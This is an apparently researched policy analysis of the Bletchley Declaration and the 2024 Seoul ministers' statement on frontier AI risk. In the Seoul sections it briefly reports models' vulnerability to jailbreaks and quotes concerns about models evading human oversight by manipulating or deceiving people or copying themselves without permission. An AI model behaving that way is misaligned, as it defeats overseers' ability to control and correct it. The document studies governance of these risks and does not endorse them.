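| Harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from "the most significant capabilities" |

The third change matters most. The draft described an AI system that tries to gain power. The final wording also covers a system that misunderstands its instructions.

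In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments say they are especially concerned about frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about its power to amplify disinformation. They also call bias, privacy, fairness and human rights "critically important", so the declaration is broader than the summit's agenda. It does not mention AI's own energy use, and it includes clean energy and climate only among the things that AI might help with.

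In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirm that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including through testing. They "encourage" developers and others to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The governments don't ask developers to give anyone access to a model, so CSIS overstates the declaration when it describes it as calling on developers to submit their models for safety testing.

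Governments set themselves a two-part agenda. Together, they would identify the risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each country would also develop its own risk-based policies, with more transparency from companies, better tests and more expertise inside government. The European Commission had wanted any common approach to fit the EU's AI legislation, and the declaration easily allows that. It says national approaches "may differ", and governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, with "as appropriate" qualifying only "act".

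The declaration lists 28 countries and the EU. The countries include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Sunak said every nation represented at the summit had signed. New Zealand was on the guest list published the day before, but joined the declaration only in October 2024. A slightly different group endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul.

The document names countries but no individuals, so it is not obvious from the text whether the agreement was between leaders or ministers. CSIS writes that leaders signed it. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, called it a "ministerial-level agreement" in May 2024 and said that the Seoul Declaration had raised it to summit level, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Yoon had an interest in this description, because it made Seoul the first agreement among leaders. But the timetable and attendance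 support him. Donelan opened the day governments agreed the text, China's representative was a vice-minister, and Sunak's group did not meet until the following day.

### The statements on testing and science

The United Kingdom issued two further texts on 2 November, both as chair's statements. They had very different groups behind them.

The first, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten company brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It does not list China, India, Brazil or any African country. The participants acknowledged that frontier models should be tested both before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in their own testing capacity, and to share results where they can do so safely.

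Sunak called this a "landmark agreement". A week later the government described it to Parliament, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as a joint agreement for testing before and after models "are rolled out". The statement itself is worded more cautiously. In it, companies and governments "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, a phrase the Toronto researchers would not count as a commitment. The statement sets no date and has no rule for a model that fails. The firmer promise is in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which says companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The government did create the first AI Safety Institute to do the work, and wanted its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

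The second statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), had much wider support. It lists every endorser of the declaration, including China, plus Mexico. The United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report that would summarise existing research on frontier AI's capabilities and risks and make no policy recommendations. This became the International AI Safety Report, which has since had further editions.

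Sunak had compared the plan to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. In the October proposal, experts nominated by governments would have compiled a report every year. Under the final arrangement, Bengio and other academics wrote the report, the governments' nominees advised them, and the United Kingdom provided the staff. The statement promised only one report, before the next summit. Governments could accept this easily because it required little of them and the report could not prescribe policy. The arrangement also gave the writers some independence from the governments they were informing.

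Participants also raised tougher measures, which the chair's summary lists without attribution. Several expected voluntary commitments to need a legal basis eventually. Others suggested that governments should presume models dangerous until proven safe, at least above a certain level of capability, or should begin testing models during training. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next two summits, a mostly virtual one that South Korea would co-host within six months and a full one in France a year later.

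## The Seoul ministers' session of 22 May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the follow-up to the Bletchley summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first evening, and ministers met in person the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. The summit's three priorities were safety, innovation and inclusivity. Inclusivity meant sharing AI's opportunities and benefits fairly, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The hosts divided the ministers' day into two sessions, "action to strengthen AI safety" and "approach for sustainability and resilience".

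### Two guest lists

The hosts scheduled an hour and a half for the leaders' session, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. President Yoon and Prime Minister Sunak chaired it and invited the other G7 leaders, Singapore, Australia and the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD, as Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*. Yang (2024), in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, lists the G7 members, Singapore, Australia and South Korea as the ten countries that backed the leaders' declaration alongside the EU. CSIS is therefore probably mistaken in writing that the session brought together the same governments as Bletchley.

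The hosts invited many more governments to the ministers' session, including China, which confirmed only shortly beforehand that it would send a senior official. Bletchley had also had a larger and a smaller session, but in Seoul the smaller group met first. Ten countries and the EU had therefore already agreed to link their AI safety institutes by the time Chinese officials joined a discussion of how such institutes should cooperate.

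Singapore took part on both days, with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joining the leaders by video and Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, attending in Seoul (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit*, 2024). The Philippines sent the head of its information technology department, Ivan John Uy, to the ministers' session. Some governments sent officials below the rank of full minister. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Shoji Nishida, who also met a German state secretary, Stefan Schnorr (Japan Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, 2024).

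Some governments had been reluctant to attend. In late April, IAPP's *Second global AI Safety Summit drawing less global interest* (2024) cited a Reuters report that Canada and the Netherlands had declined and that leading officials from the United States and the EU were unsure about attending. Canada eventually took part. The Netherlands endorsed the ministers' statement but does not appear on the official list of participants.

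Ministers probably had little influence on the statement during the meeting. On 13 May, nine days earlier, the secretariat of the Council of the EU was already asking member states to approve the EU's signature of all three Seoul texts (Council of the EU, *Bericht an den Rat und Ersuchen*, 2024). Donelan also heard from British companies late, meeting more than 50 senior business representatives on 14 May to discuss their hopes for the summit (techUK, 2024).

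### How many governments came

Official figures for attendance range from 19 countries to 30. The British technology minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons the next day, in the debate titled *AI Seoul Summit*, that "more than 28 nations, the EU and the UN" had taken part. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) wrote that Australia had joined 27 other countries and the EU. Most of the differences arise because the figures cover different things.

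| Source | Figure | What it most likely covers |
|---|---|---|
| Programme, *AI Seoul Summit* | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Everyone taking part in the International AI Safety Report |
| Participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* | 20 governments, the European Commission, the OECD and the UN | Both days of the summit |
| Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | 19 countries, the European Commission and the UN | Delegations at the ministers' session |
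| Asia Business Daily | 21 delegations | The same, with the EU and the UN in the total |
| Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 28 countries and the EU | Perhaps the endorsers of the ministers' statement plus China |

The hosts' figure of 30 matches the report's advisory panel, which had experts from 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN, so it describes governments connected with the summit rather than those that travelled to Seoul. Italy and the OECD are on the British list but not the Japanese one, and both were on the guest list for the leaders' video call. The Japanese figure also matches a Yonhap report carried by the Philippine News Agency, *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). Nineteen countries is therefore the best estimate for the ministers' session. Bhatti's "more than 28" is hard to reconcile with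 any of the lists.

Nine of the 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement are missing from the Japanese list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Japan listed only the "main participants", so a diplomat from one of these countries may have attended. But the Korean total of 21 delegations is too low to include all nine, and a third of the endorsing countries probably had no delegation at the meeting.

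China attended but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted on the day. The British government's closing press release welcomed China's participation but did not mention that China had not signed. When the Labour MP Chris Bryant asked in the Commons whether it had, Bhatti didn't answer, and later said only that it was important for China "to be in the room".

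By the Korean count, 22 people from companies, universities and civil society also took part in the ministers' session. The British list has 27 such organisations for the two days, so some may have joined only the leaders' call. The companies at the ministers' session included Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung and China's Tencent. Bryant complained that nobody represented the creative industries, although a Reuters report carried by Fox News (2024) listed copyright among the day's subjects.

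### The sitting on AI safety

The hosts planned this sitting around the national AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, both of which governments had set up at Bletchley. Participants would present their institutes' work and discuss how experts could cooperate across borders. They would also use the report's interim edition to discuss risks from current and near-future models, ways to reduce those risks, and how to finish the report before the next summit in France.

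The institutes were at very different stages. Bhatti said that the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU had all established state-backed bodies for frontier AI safety since Bletchley. CSIS more cautiously described several of these as announcements, though Japan's institute had opened in February. Britain's was the furthest ahead, and had published tests of five publicly available models two days before the ministers met. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, several of the models had PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. Several could solve simple cybersecurity challenges but had trouble with advanced ones. None could finish longer, more complex tasks without human oversight. All five were "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

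The United States also wanted to lead this work. As the summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans for a global network of institutes and a meeting of its members near San Francisco later in the year, according to Table.Media's *AI Seoul Summit*. Ministers at the safety sitting could therefore discuss an arrangement that already had members, a sponsor and a planned meeting.

The interim report had been out for only five days, so few ministers can have studied it closely. Bhatti told Parliament that the report had found limitations in every existing method of assessing the risks of advanced models. It also reported that experts disagreed about how capable AI already was and how it would develop. These findings were a good reason to fund better tests, but they gave ministers little help in deciding how much risk to accept.

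Donelan opened the day by urging governments to match the pace of AI development. At Bletchley she had cited the quick international action behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. In Seoul she said that governments had acted "even faster" on AI safety. The comparison is generous, since the protocol requires countries to phase out particular chemicals and the Seoul texts impose no obligations. Donelan said that "phase two", from Seoul to France, would improve the testing of frontier models and reduce risks outside the models themselves.

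Nishida presented Japan's new institute and said it would work with foreign partners on an interoperable standard for assessing risk. Such a standard would let an institute in one country use another's results without repeating every test. Nishida also reported on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, through which Japan was promoting the G7's principles. Japan thus used the session to connect a G7 project with the summits, some of whose participants had not helped negotiate that project.

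The British government reported that China "engaged in" the discussion on safety, which covered possible areas of collaboration before the summit in France. It did not report what the Chinese officials said. One Chinese guest, Brian Tse, published a lightly edited transcript of his remarks. He heads Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance.

Tse argued that uncertainty about AI's future was a reason for precaution, and asked governments to do three things. First, they should agree on "red lines", meaning risks that the international community may find intolerable. These could draw on the Bletchley Declaration and on a recent meeting in Beijing where leading scientists had named deception and autonomous replication among five such lines. Second, they should test models continuously for early warning signs, through a network covering every major centre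 of frontier AI development. Third, they should decide in advance what to do if a model crossed a threshold. For example, they could require more research, assurances and human oversight until developers had shown the model to be safe.

The proposal for a testing network was awkward for the hosts because the network that leaders had agreed the evening before did not include China. Tse told the meeting that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing for cybersecurity problems and jailbreaks. Several academic laboratories were studying whether models could act autonomously or help people misuse science. These examples show that foreign institutes would have had Chinese counterparts to work with, though not that China's tests were as thorough as Britain's.

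Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Tom Lue of Google DeepMind attended, but the hosts' accounts do not include their remarks. Sixteen companies had made voluntary safety commitments the day before. Donelan presented the commitments and the ministers' statement as complementary, with companies setting limits for their own models and governments deciding when risks become severe.

### The sitting on sustainability and resilience

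The hosts explained the session's purpose in the programme. They argued that governments have to guarantee that AI is safe and trustworthy if people are to benefit from it. In their view, this requires more than improving the models. Governments must also make society more resilient to AI's worst effects and encourage responsible use, so that the public accepts the technology and its "technological and industrial advancement" can then be sustainable.

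Sustainability in this argument is mainly about whether AI can go on developing. The environment comes into it as one of the four harms that the hosts wanted ministers to discuss:

- threats to energy supplies and the environment
- effects on the labour market
- mass production of misinformation and disinformation
- stronger "unethical bias"

Resilience is a better response to some of these harms than to others. A country can prepare for disruption in the labour market by retraining workers, or for disinformation by teaching people to check what they read. It is less obvious how a society could become resilient to the electricity consumption of data centres, other than by building more power stations. Lee preferred to reduce the consumption. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, he promised to share successful examples of low-power AI chips with other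 countries. This was also good industrial policy for South Korea, a major chip producer, and its science ministry told reporters that the ministers' statement included the country's "vision" for such chips.

Donelan came closer to the session programme's idea of resilience. On the day of the session she announced £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning ways to protect society as a whole and help its institutions and infrastructure adapt to AI. Researchers had to be based in the United Kingdom, though the government encouraged them to work with colleagues abroad. The UK's safety institute was to run the grants programme, so at least one country had a budget and an organisation for resilience. Tse used "resilience" to mean preparedness for major global risks, and asked for special support for poorer countries.

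Accounts of what ministers discussed overlap only partly. Japan's ministry says they considered "potential solutions" to energy and environmental threats, effects on the labour market, and the mass generation of false information. Asia Business Daily mentions energy, the environment and employment. Reuters reported that the day's talks covered job security, copyright and inequality. None of the three mentions bias, which was on the programme, and ministers may have barely discussed it.

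The British account is the most one-sided. Bhatti told Parliament that ministers had held "in depth discussions about AI safety", followed by talks on innovation and inclusivity, but did not mention the sitting on sustainability and resilience. Severe risks also came first in the British press release on the outcome, where AI's energy use appeared only in a quotation from Lee. The Korean hosts, by contrast, told journalists that low-power chips were one of the main points. Each co-chair seems to have emphasised the part of the day that best suited its domestic policy.

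Much of the session is still not public. The hosts did not name the head of each delegation in the participants list, and the three governments' accounts do not attribute any remark in the resilience sitting to a particular country. Uy's published comments, in *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), endorse safety, innovation and inclusivity in general terms, and it is unclear whether he made them in the meeting. Journalists saw at least some of the proceedings, and AFP's *Ministers hold session on safety at the AI Seoul Summit* has footage of Donelan telling colleagues that they had "a joint mission to grip the risks". But there is no public transcript to show whether ministers disagreed about jobs or energy, or whether any changed position.

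### Did these subjects belong in one meeting?

South Korea wanted a broader meeting than Bletchley. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, told reporters that participants would discuss AI's risks and its benefits "in a balanced manner". A better reason for the second session was that safeguards fail, as the British tests had just shown with all five models. A government that expects some failures should test models and also build resilience by preparing hospitals, elections and employers for those failures.

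The evidence was also hard to divide by topic, since Bhatti's summary of the interim report covered disruption to the labour market, inequality and disinformation as well as the difficulty of assessing advanced models. Most of the governments present had no leading AI company to regulate and would have had little to contribute to a meeting about frontier testing alone. Rwanda and the Philippines, for example, could do little about how an American laboratory trains a model, but they would have to deal with its effects on jobs and public debate.

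CSIS saw "some merit" in the complaint that extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. Time was short, since three minutes from each of the 21 delegations and 22 other guests would have taken more than two hours before anyone could reply. Energy and jobs were also largely outside these ministers' portfolios.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, wanted companies to prove that their systems met compulsory safety standards before selling them. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that "we need to move past voluntary" measures. Resilience could become a way to avoid compulsory standards, because it means society adjusts to harm that developers might have prevented. Lee, however, told Reuters that safe public use required "flexible laws and regulations".

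At the AI Global Forum, which South Korea's foreign ministry held in parallel, Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, said that risks depend on "the application, not the technology", and recommended regulating particular uses rather than general-purpose models. If that is right, jobs and disinformation should have been at the centre of the ministers' agenda. But it is a weak argument against testing models, because if a model can help somebody make a weapon, any user who gets past its safeguards can get that help, whatever application its developer had in mind.

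The hosts had good reasons to put both safety and sustainability and resilience on the agenda, but they prepared only the safety discussion properly. For safety, ministers had institutes to report on their work, a scientific assessment to discuss and a deadline in France. For sustainability and resilience, they had a list of harms in the programme and a request to "explore resolutions". The programme contained no proposal for a report on AI's energy use, a group of labour ministries or a date for returning to the subject. Fourteen companies promised that day to create jobs, help vulnerable people and identify AI-generated content with methods such as watermarking, but they did so at the Global Forum, outside the ministers' session.

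In the Commons on 23 May, the Scottish National Party MP Kirsty Blackman asked whether the government was considering the climate impact of AI's heavy electricity use. Bhatti replied that computing power would be "hugely important" for predicting how the climate changes, but did not address the electricity use.

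## The Seoul Ministerial Statement, clause by clause

The ministers' statement of 22 May 2024 has 19 numbered paragraphs: two of preamble, six on safety, four on innovation, three on inclusivity and four under the heading "Way Forward". The ministers organised it by the three priorities that leaders had discussed the evening before, and gave no separate heading to sustainability and resilience, the subject of the second sitting.

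### The leaders spoke first

In the G7 and the G20, ministers usually agree a text and leaders then take it up, but in Seoul the leaders went first. In their preamble, the ministers refer to the priorities "discussed on day 1" and write that they "now seek to focus on actionable items to implement them". They don't name, welcome or endorse the leaders' declaration. The hosts had not invited 17 of the 27 countries to the leaders' session, and with this wording those governments could adopt the priorities without endorsing a text they had no part in.

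The reversal probably affected the order of publication more than the drafting, because EU member states were considering all three Seoul texts by 13 May. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), written by a reporter who attended, describes the agreements as "largely set in stone before delegates even arrived".

The leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), has nine fairly general paragraphs. Leaders recognise the importance of compatible national AI rules, continue their support for the Hiroshima code and "note" the safety commitments that 16 companies had just made. They support the creation of AI safety institutes and list other bodies they want to work with, including the UN and the Council of Europe. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, the declaration mostly repeats what governments had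 agreed at Bletchley but adds the call for compatible rules. Leaders also added that policy frameworks should promote "environmentally sustainable development and use of technology and infrastructure". At Bletchley, governments had mentioned the climate only as something AI might help with.

Asia News Network's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* quoted Wang Yun-jong, the South Korean security official, as saying that the leaders' session would "focus more on responding to the related risks". But only the ministers' statement covers weapons and risk thresholds. The ministers kept the leaders' references to human rights but left out those to democratic values, the rule of law, the Hiroshima code and the companies' commitments. They also cut "gender" from the phrase "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity". The hosts' public accounts don't explain these changes,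 but the ministers' text had to suit a wider range of governments.

### Outside evaluation and risk thresholds

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognize that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI, promoting outside evaluations and identifying risk thresholds. This is weaker than a promise to do these things. The frameworks would cover "commercially or publicly available" models, so a company could use a powerful model internally without coming under them. Each government would promote outside evaluation only for models developed in its own jurisdiction, and most of the 27 had no frontier developer. The ministers want these evaluations to be "credible" and "external", but they don't specify who should carry them out or whether developers must give evaluators access before release.

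A framework in this sense could be a licensing law or a page of guidance, so Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Chris McClean of Avanade, a technology consultancy, could both have accepted paragraph 1.2 despite their opposing views on regulation. Davies wanted something close to licensing. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Davies argued that regulators need the legal power to keep a product off the market, because in a voluntary system companies "can simply decide to walk away". McClean argued that regulation "has never been able to keep up with innovation".

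The ministers define a threshold as the point at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". To apply one, an evaluator would decide which capabilities could do great harm, then test whether a model has them, ignoring its safeguards. If the threshold were the ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, a model with that ability would be over it even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. The evaluator would then judge whether the refusals and other safeguards were good enough. The ministers list factors to consider in assessing a model's risk, including how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people might foreseeably misuse it, what larger system it is part of and how widely people use it.

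Measuring capabilities separately from safeguards makes sense because safeguards fail, as the British tests of five models had just shown. But the ministers did not agree on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. The companies had gone further the day before, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Computer Weekly's news report, also headed *AI Seoul Summit*, credited the governments with setting "red lines" and explained a threshold as the point where risks become "unacceptable" without safeguards. The ministers used the word "severe", which describes the size of a risk but doesn't require anyone to stop.

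### Weapons and the evasion of oversight

In paragraph 1.3 the ministers recognize that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. "Meaningfully" presumably excludes help that anyone could get from a search engine. "Non-state actors" covers terrorists and criminals but leaves out governments' weapons programmes.

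At Bletchley six months earlier, governments had named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern, but not chemistry. The interim scientific report's section on the misuse of science covered only biology, and at the ministers' session Brian Tse of Concordia AI asked for it to cover chemistry too. The ministers' statement already mentioned chemical weapons. It did not mention cybersecurity, even though Britain's safety institute had just tested models for hacking skills.

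The ministers also affirm the importance of acting consistently with international law. They name human rights law, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. These rules already had legal force, and the statement does not extend them. The ministers added "in accordance with each state's obligations", which was useful because the endorsers' obligations differed. Israel, for example, had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not ratified it.

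In paragraph 1.4, ministers recognize that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". For example, a model might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission. An evaluator would need different tests for capability and propensity, because capability is what a model can do if somebody tries to bring it out, and propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed.

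The Bletchley draft had included a line about AI systems that seek influence, but governments removed it. The Seoul ministers came close to restoring the idea, in more detail. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia endorsed the statement, as did the countries where most frontier developers are based.

The next sentence is more cautious. The ministers "note the importance of gathering further empirical data" on models with advanced agentic capabilities, meaning models that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They also "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse and misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), including by working with companies on safeguards. The UK government announced that countries had "committed to working with companies" on this, but the ministers' wording falls just short of a commitment.

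In paragraph 1.5, the ministers acknowledge the importance of "constructive dialogue with developers" and reaffirm developers' "particular responsibility" for safety. In the Bletchley Declaration, this responsibility was "particularly strong" and included testing. The change is probably minor, because the Seoul ministers deal with evaluation elsewhere.

### The task with a deadline

The ministers return to thresholds in paragraph W3, near the end of the statement. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This is the only task in the statement for which governments set themselves a date. In paragraph W2 they also look forward to the final scientific report before that summit, but Yoshua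 Bengio's group was writing it.

The deadline was less firm than it looks. CSIS expected the French summit in early 2025, while the Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024) gave the date only as "likely in 2025". The ministers didn't assign anyone to collect or write the proposals, or specify who would consider them. A few governments could have met the wording of W3 by circulating a discussion paper.

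Announcements and news reports made it sound firmer. The British press release described countries as agreeing for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, went further, reporting that they would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". The ministers never call the thresholds shared. Working together on them suggests a common result, but W3 would also allow several conflicting sets of proposals.

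Even so, W3 is the most useful paragraph in the statement, because anyone could check whether proposals existed by the time the French summit opened. The Guardian objected that the Seoul agreements lacked "sufficient detail to identify whether or not someone is trying to follow them", which is fair for most of the ministers' text but not for W3.

The ministers begin the paragraph by acknowledging the need for both more data and "empirically grounded, proactive measures". People outside government disagreed about which should come first. Davies pointed out that governments did not wait for a body of evidence before regulating medicines, but gave regulators real powers, and the standards developed from there. Computer Weekly reported that Jamie Moles of ExtraHop, a cybersecurity firm, thought the technology had to develop further before governments intervened. W3 is compatible with both views,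 although a government that did nothing until it had conclusive data would be ignoring the word "proactive".

### Two texts on the safety institutes

Leaders and ministers both addressed cooperation among AI safety institutes. The leaders put the details in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, an annex to their declaration. In it, they express a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", without defining the term "key partners". They intend to coordinate their work, set priorities and report progress, and to use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate".

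The annex also has a list of steps that cooperation "may include":

- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging tests and datasets, or creating them jointly
- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting good security practices in research

Because the clause uses "may", governments can choose among the options it lists. The Guardian nevertheless reported that the institutes "will begin sharing information about models".

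The ministers took up only a few of the options, but they used a firmer verb. In paragraph 1.6 they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. Evaluation datasets are sets of questions and tasks that testers give to a model. They are sensitive because if the questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well without having the skill being tested. The ministers do not mention incidents or the exchange of information about particular models. They write of "partnerships" between institutes, but not of a network.

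The ministers also wrote "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions" throughout, so that countries without an institute could take part. They added that testing methods need to take account of the world's cultural and linguistic diversity, a point the leaders had not made. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Tagalog, and a test written only in English wouldn't detect the problem.

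Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute called deeper cooperation among the institutes "a very practical outcome" of the summit and thought the network now needed a coordinator. CSIS also counted the annex among the summit's substantive results. Both were right to highlight this cooperation, but it came mainly from the leaders' text. The ministers got 17 more countries to agree to a milder version.

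### Where the second sitting went

The statement covers the second sitting mainly in paragraph 2.4, the last paragraph on innovation. It has four sentences and about 100 words, compared with almost 700 words on safety. The only other mention of resilience is in paragraph W1, where the ministers thank the hosts for their efforts on the day's two agendas.

The ministers "recognize the importance of sustainability and resilience in the ecosystem for AI innovation". Here resilience is a quality of the system in which companies and researchers develop AI. The hosts' programme, *AI Seoul Summit*, used the word differently: governments had to make society resilient against AI's worst effects. A reader who had not seen the programme could not tell that ministers had met to discuss how societies might protect themselves.

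Of the four harms the programme listed for the sitting to consider, the statement retains the most on **energy and the environment**, though in a reduced form. The ministers encourage AI developers and deployers (the organisations that put models to use) to "take into consideration" their potential environmental footprint, and encourage "efforts by companies to promote" efficient models, low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. These examples are more specific than anything in the leaders' declaration. But the leaders had written about what policy frameworks should do, which is a matter for governments, while the ministers left the subject to companies. They didn't ask companies to measure their electricity use, publish it or reduce it by any amount. They also didn't address the threat to energy supplies, which was the problem the programme had described. Energy security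 appears later in the statement as one of the global challenges that AI could help to solve.

The statement narrows **the labour market** to training. The ministers "welcome collaborative efforts to explore measures" for teaching workers new skills, so that they become "confident users and developers of AI". They give innovation and productivity as the purpose, and don't acknowledge that anyone might lose a job. In paragraph 2.2 they also hope that AI will "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety". In *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, Mia Leslie of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, welcomed the summit's recognition of work as "an immediate and pressing issue". The discussions may have treated it that way, but the statement hardly does.

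The words **misinformation and disinformation** do not appear in the statement, although the governments at Bletchley had named disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify and had noted the danger of deceptive content. The ministers mention "manipulation and deception" only as ways for a model to evade the people overseeing it. They promise more digital literacy, which could help people recognise false content, but they give closing digital divides as the reason.

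The Seoul ministers also left out **bias**, at least by name. At Bletchley, governments had listed fairness and the reduction of bias among the issues that needed attention. The similar list of principles in paragraph 1.1 of the Seoul statement covers transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight, but not fairness or bias. The ministers do express concern for diversity of language and culture in testing and development, which would catch some kinds of bias but would do little for a woman whom a recruitment system ranks below equally qualified men.

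The ministers open the safety section by calling it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". The phrase is too general to give any government a reason to work on disinformation or bias, although it must include both, and one could argue that nothing was lost. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, praised the summit for paying more attention to known harms, citing the British research grants on systemic risk. Those grants are a better example of that attention than the ministers' text.

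Copyright and inequality were not on the programme's list, but the day's talks covered them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and the statement addresses both. Ministers mention copyright in paragraph 2.1 and promise in 2.3 to safeguard intellectual property while widening access to AI. The three paragraphs on inclusivity deal with unequal access at length. Both subjects fitted the headings of innovation and inclusivity. Disinformation and bias would have fitted most easily under safety, but the drafters concentrated on frontier models there.

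### Who is to do what

The table gives the main verbs of every paragraph after the preamble, and the people who would have to act.

| Paragraph and subject | Main verbs | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 The full range of AI risks | "it is imperative", "encourage" (twice) | "All relevant actors", including developers and deployers |
| 1.2 Frameworks, evaluation, thresholds | "recognize our role", "recognize our increasing role", "acknowledge our role" | Governments, with others on thresholds |
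| 1.3 Chemical and biological weapons | "recognize", "affirm", "stress" | States, under existing law |
| 1.4 Evasion of oversight | "recognize", "note", "acknowledge" | Implicitly, governments and developers |
| 1.5 Developers' responsibility | "acknowledge", "recognize" | Mainly developers |
| 1.6 AI safety institutes | "affirm", "plan", "aim" | Governments, through their institutes |
| 2.1 Governance that helps innovation | "recognize" (twice) | Governments |
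| 2.2 AI in public services and industry | "recognize", "intend" | Governments |
| 2.3 Access to AI resources | "are committed" (twice) | Governments |
| 2.4 Sustainability and resilience | "recognize", "encourage" (twice), "welcome" | Companies, and whoever is working on retraining |
| 3.1 Sharing AI's benefits | "recognize" (twice), "seek", "intend" | Governments |
| 3.2 Education and joint research | "are committed", "recognize", "seek" | Governments |
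| 3.3 AI for global challenges | "are committed", "seek" | Governments |
| W1 Thanks to the hosts | "commend" | Nobody |
| W2 The scientific report | "note", "resolve", "look forward" | Governments and the report's writers |
| W3 Thresholds before the French summit | "acknowledge", "plan" | Governments, with companies, civil society and academics |
| W4 Further cooperation | "reaffirm", "look forward" | Governments |

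All four uses of "are committed" concern the spread of AI: wider access for small firms and researchers, more AI education and progress in the technology itself. The firmest verbs on safety are "plan" and "resolve". But the firmest promises are also among the vaguest, so the verbs alone don't show that ministers cared more about promoting AI than about controlling it. Almost any technology policy would count as "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation". The safety plans refer to things whose existence can be checked, such as datasets, testing guidelines and proposals for thresholds. The University of Toronto researchers who assess summit pledges would probably find those plans easier to assess.

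The British government's page for the Seoul Ministerial Statement describes it as agreement on "concrete steps to advance AI safety". Of the six paragraphs on safety, only 1.6 contains steps that governments plan to take themselves. W3 adds the work on thresholds.

In paragraph 2.4, the ministers don't plan, intend or commit to anything. Asia Business Daily reported that Lee Jong-ho had opened the day by promising to look for "concrete and practical measures" on safety and sustainable development. The statement omits the most practical offer on energy, Lee's promise to share examples of low-power chips.

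### Who endorsed the texts, and who did not

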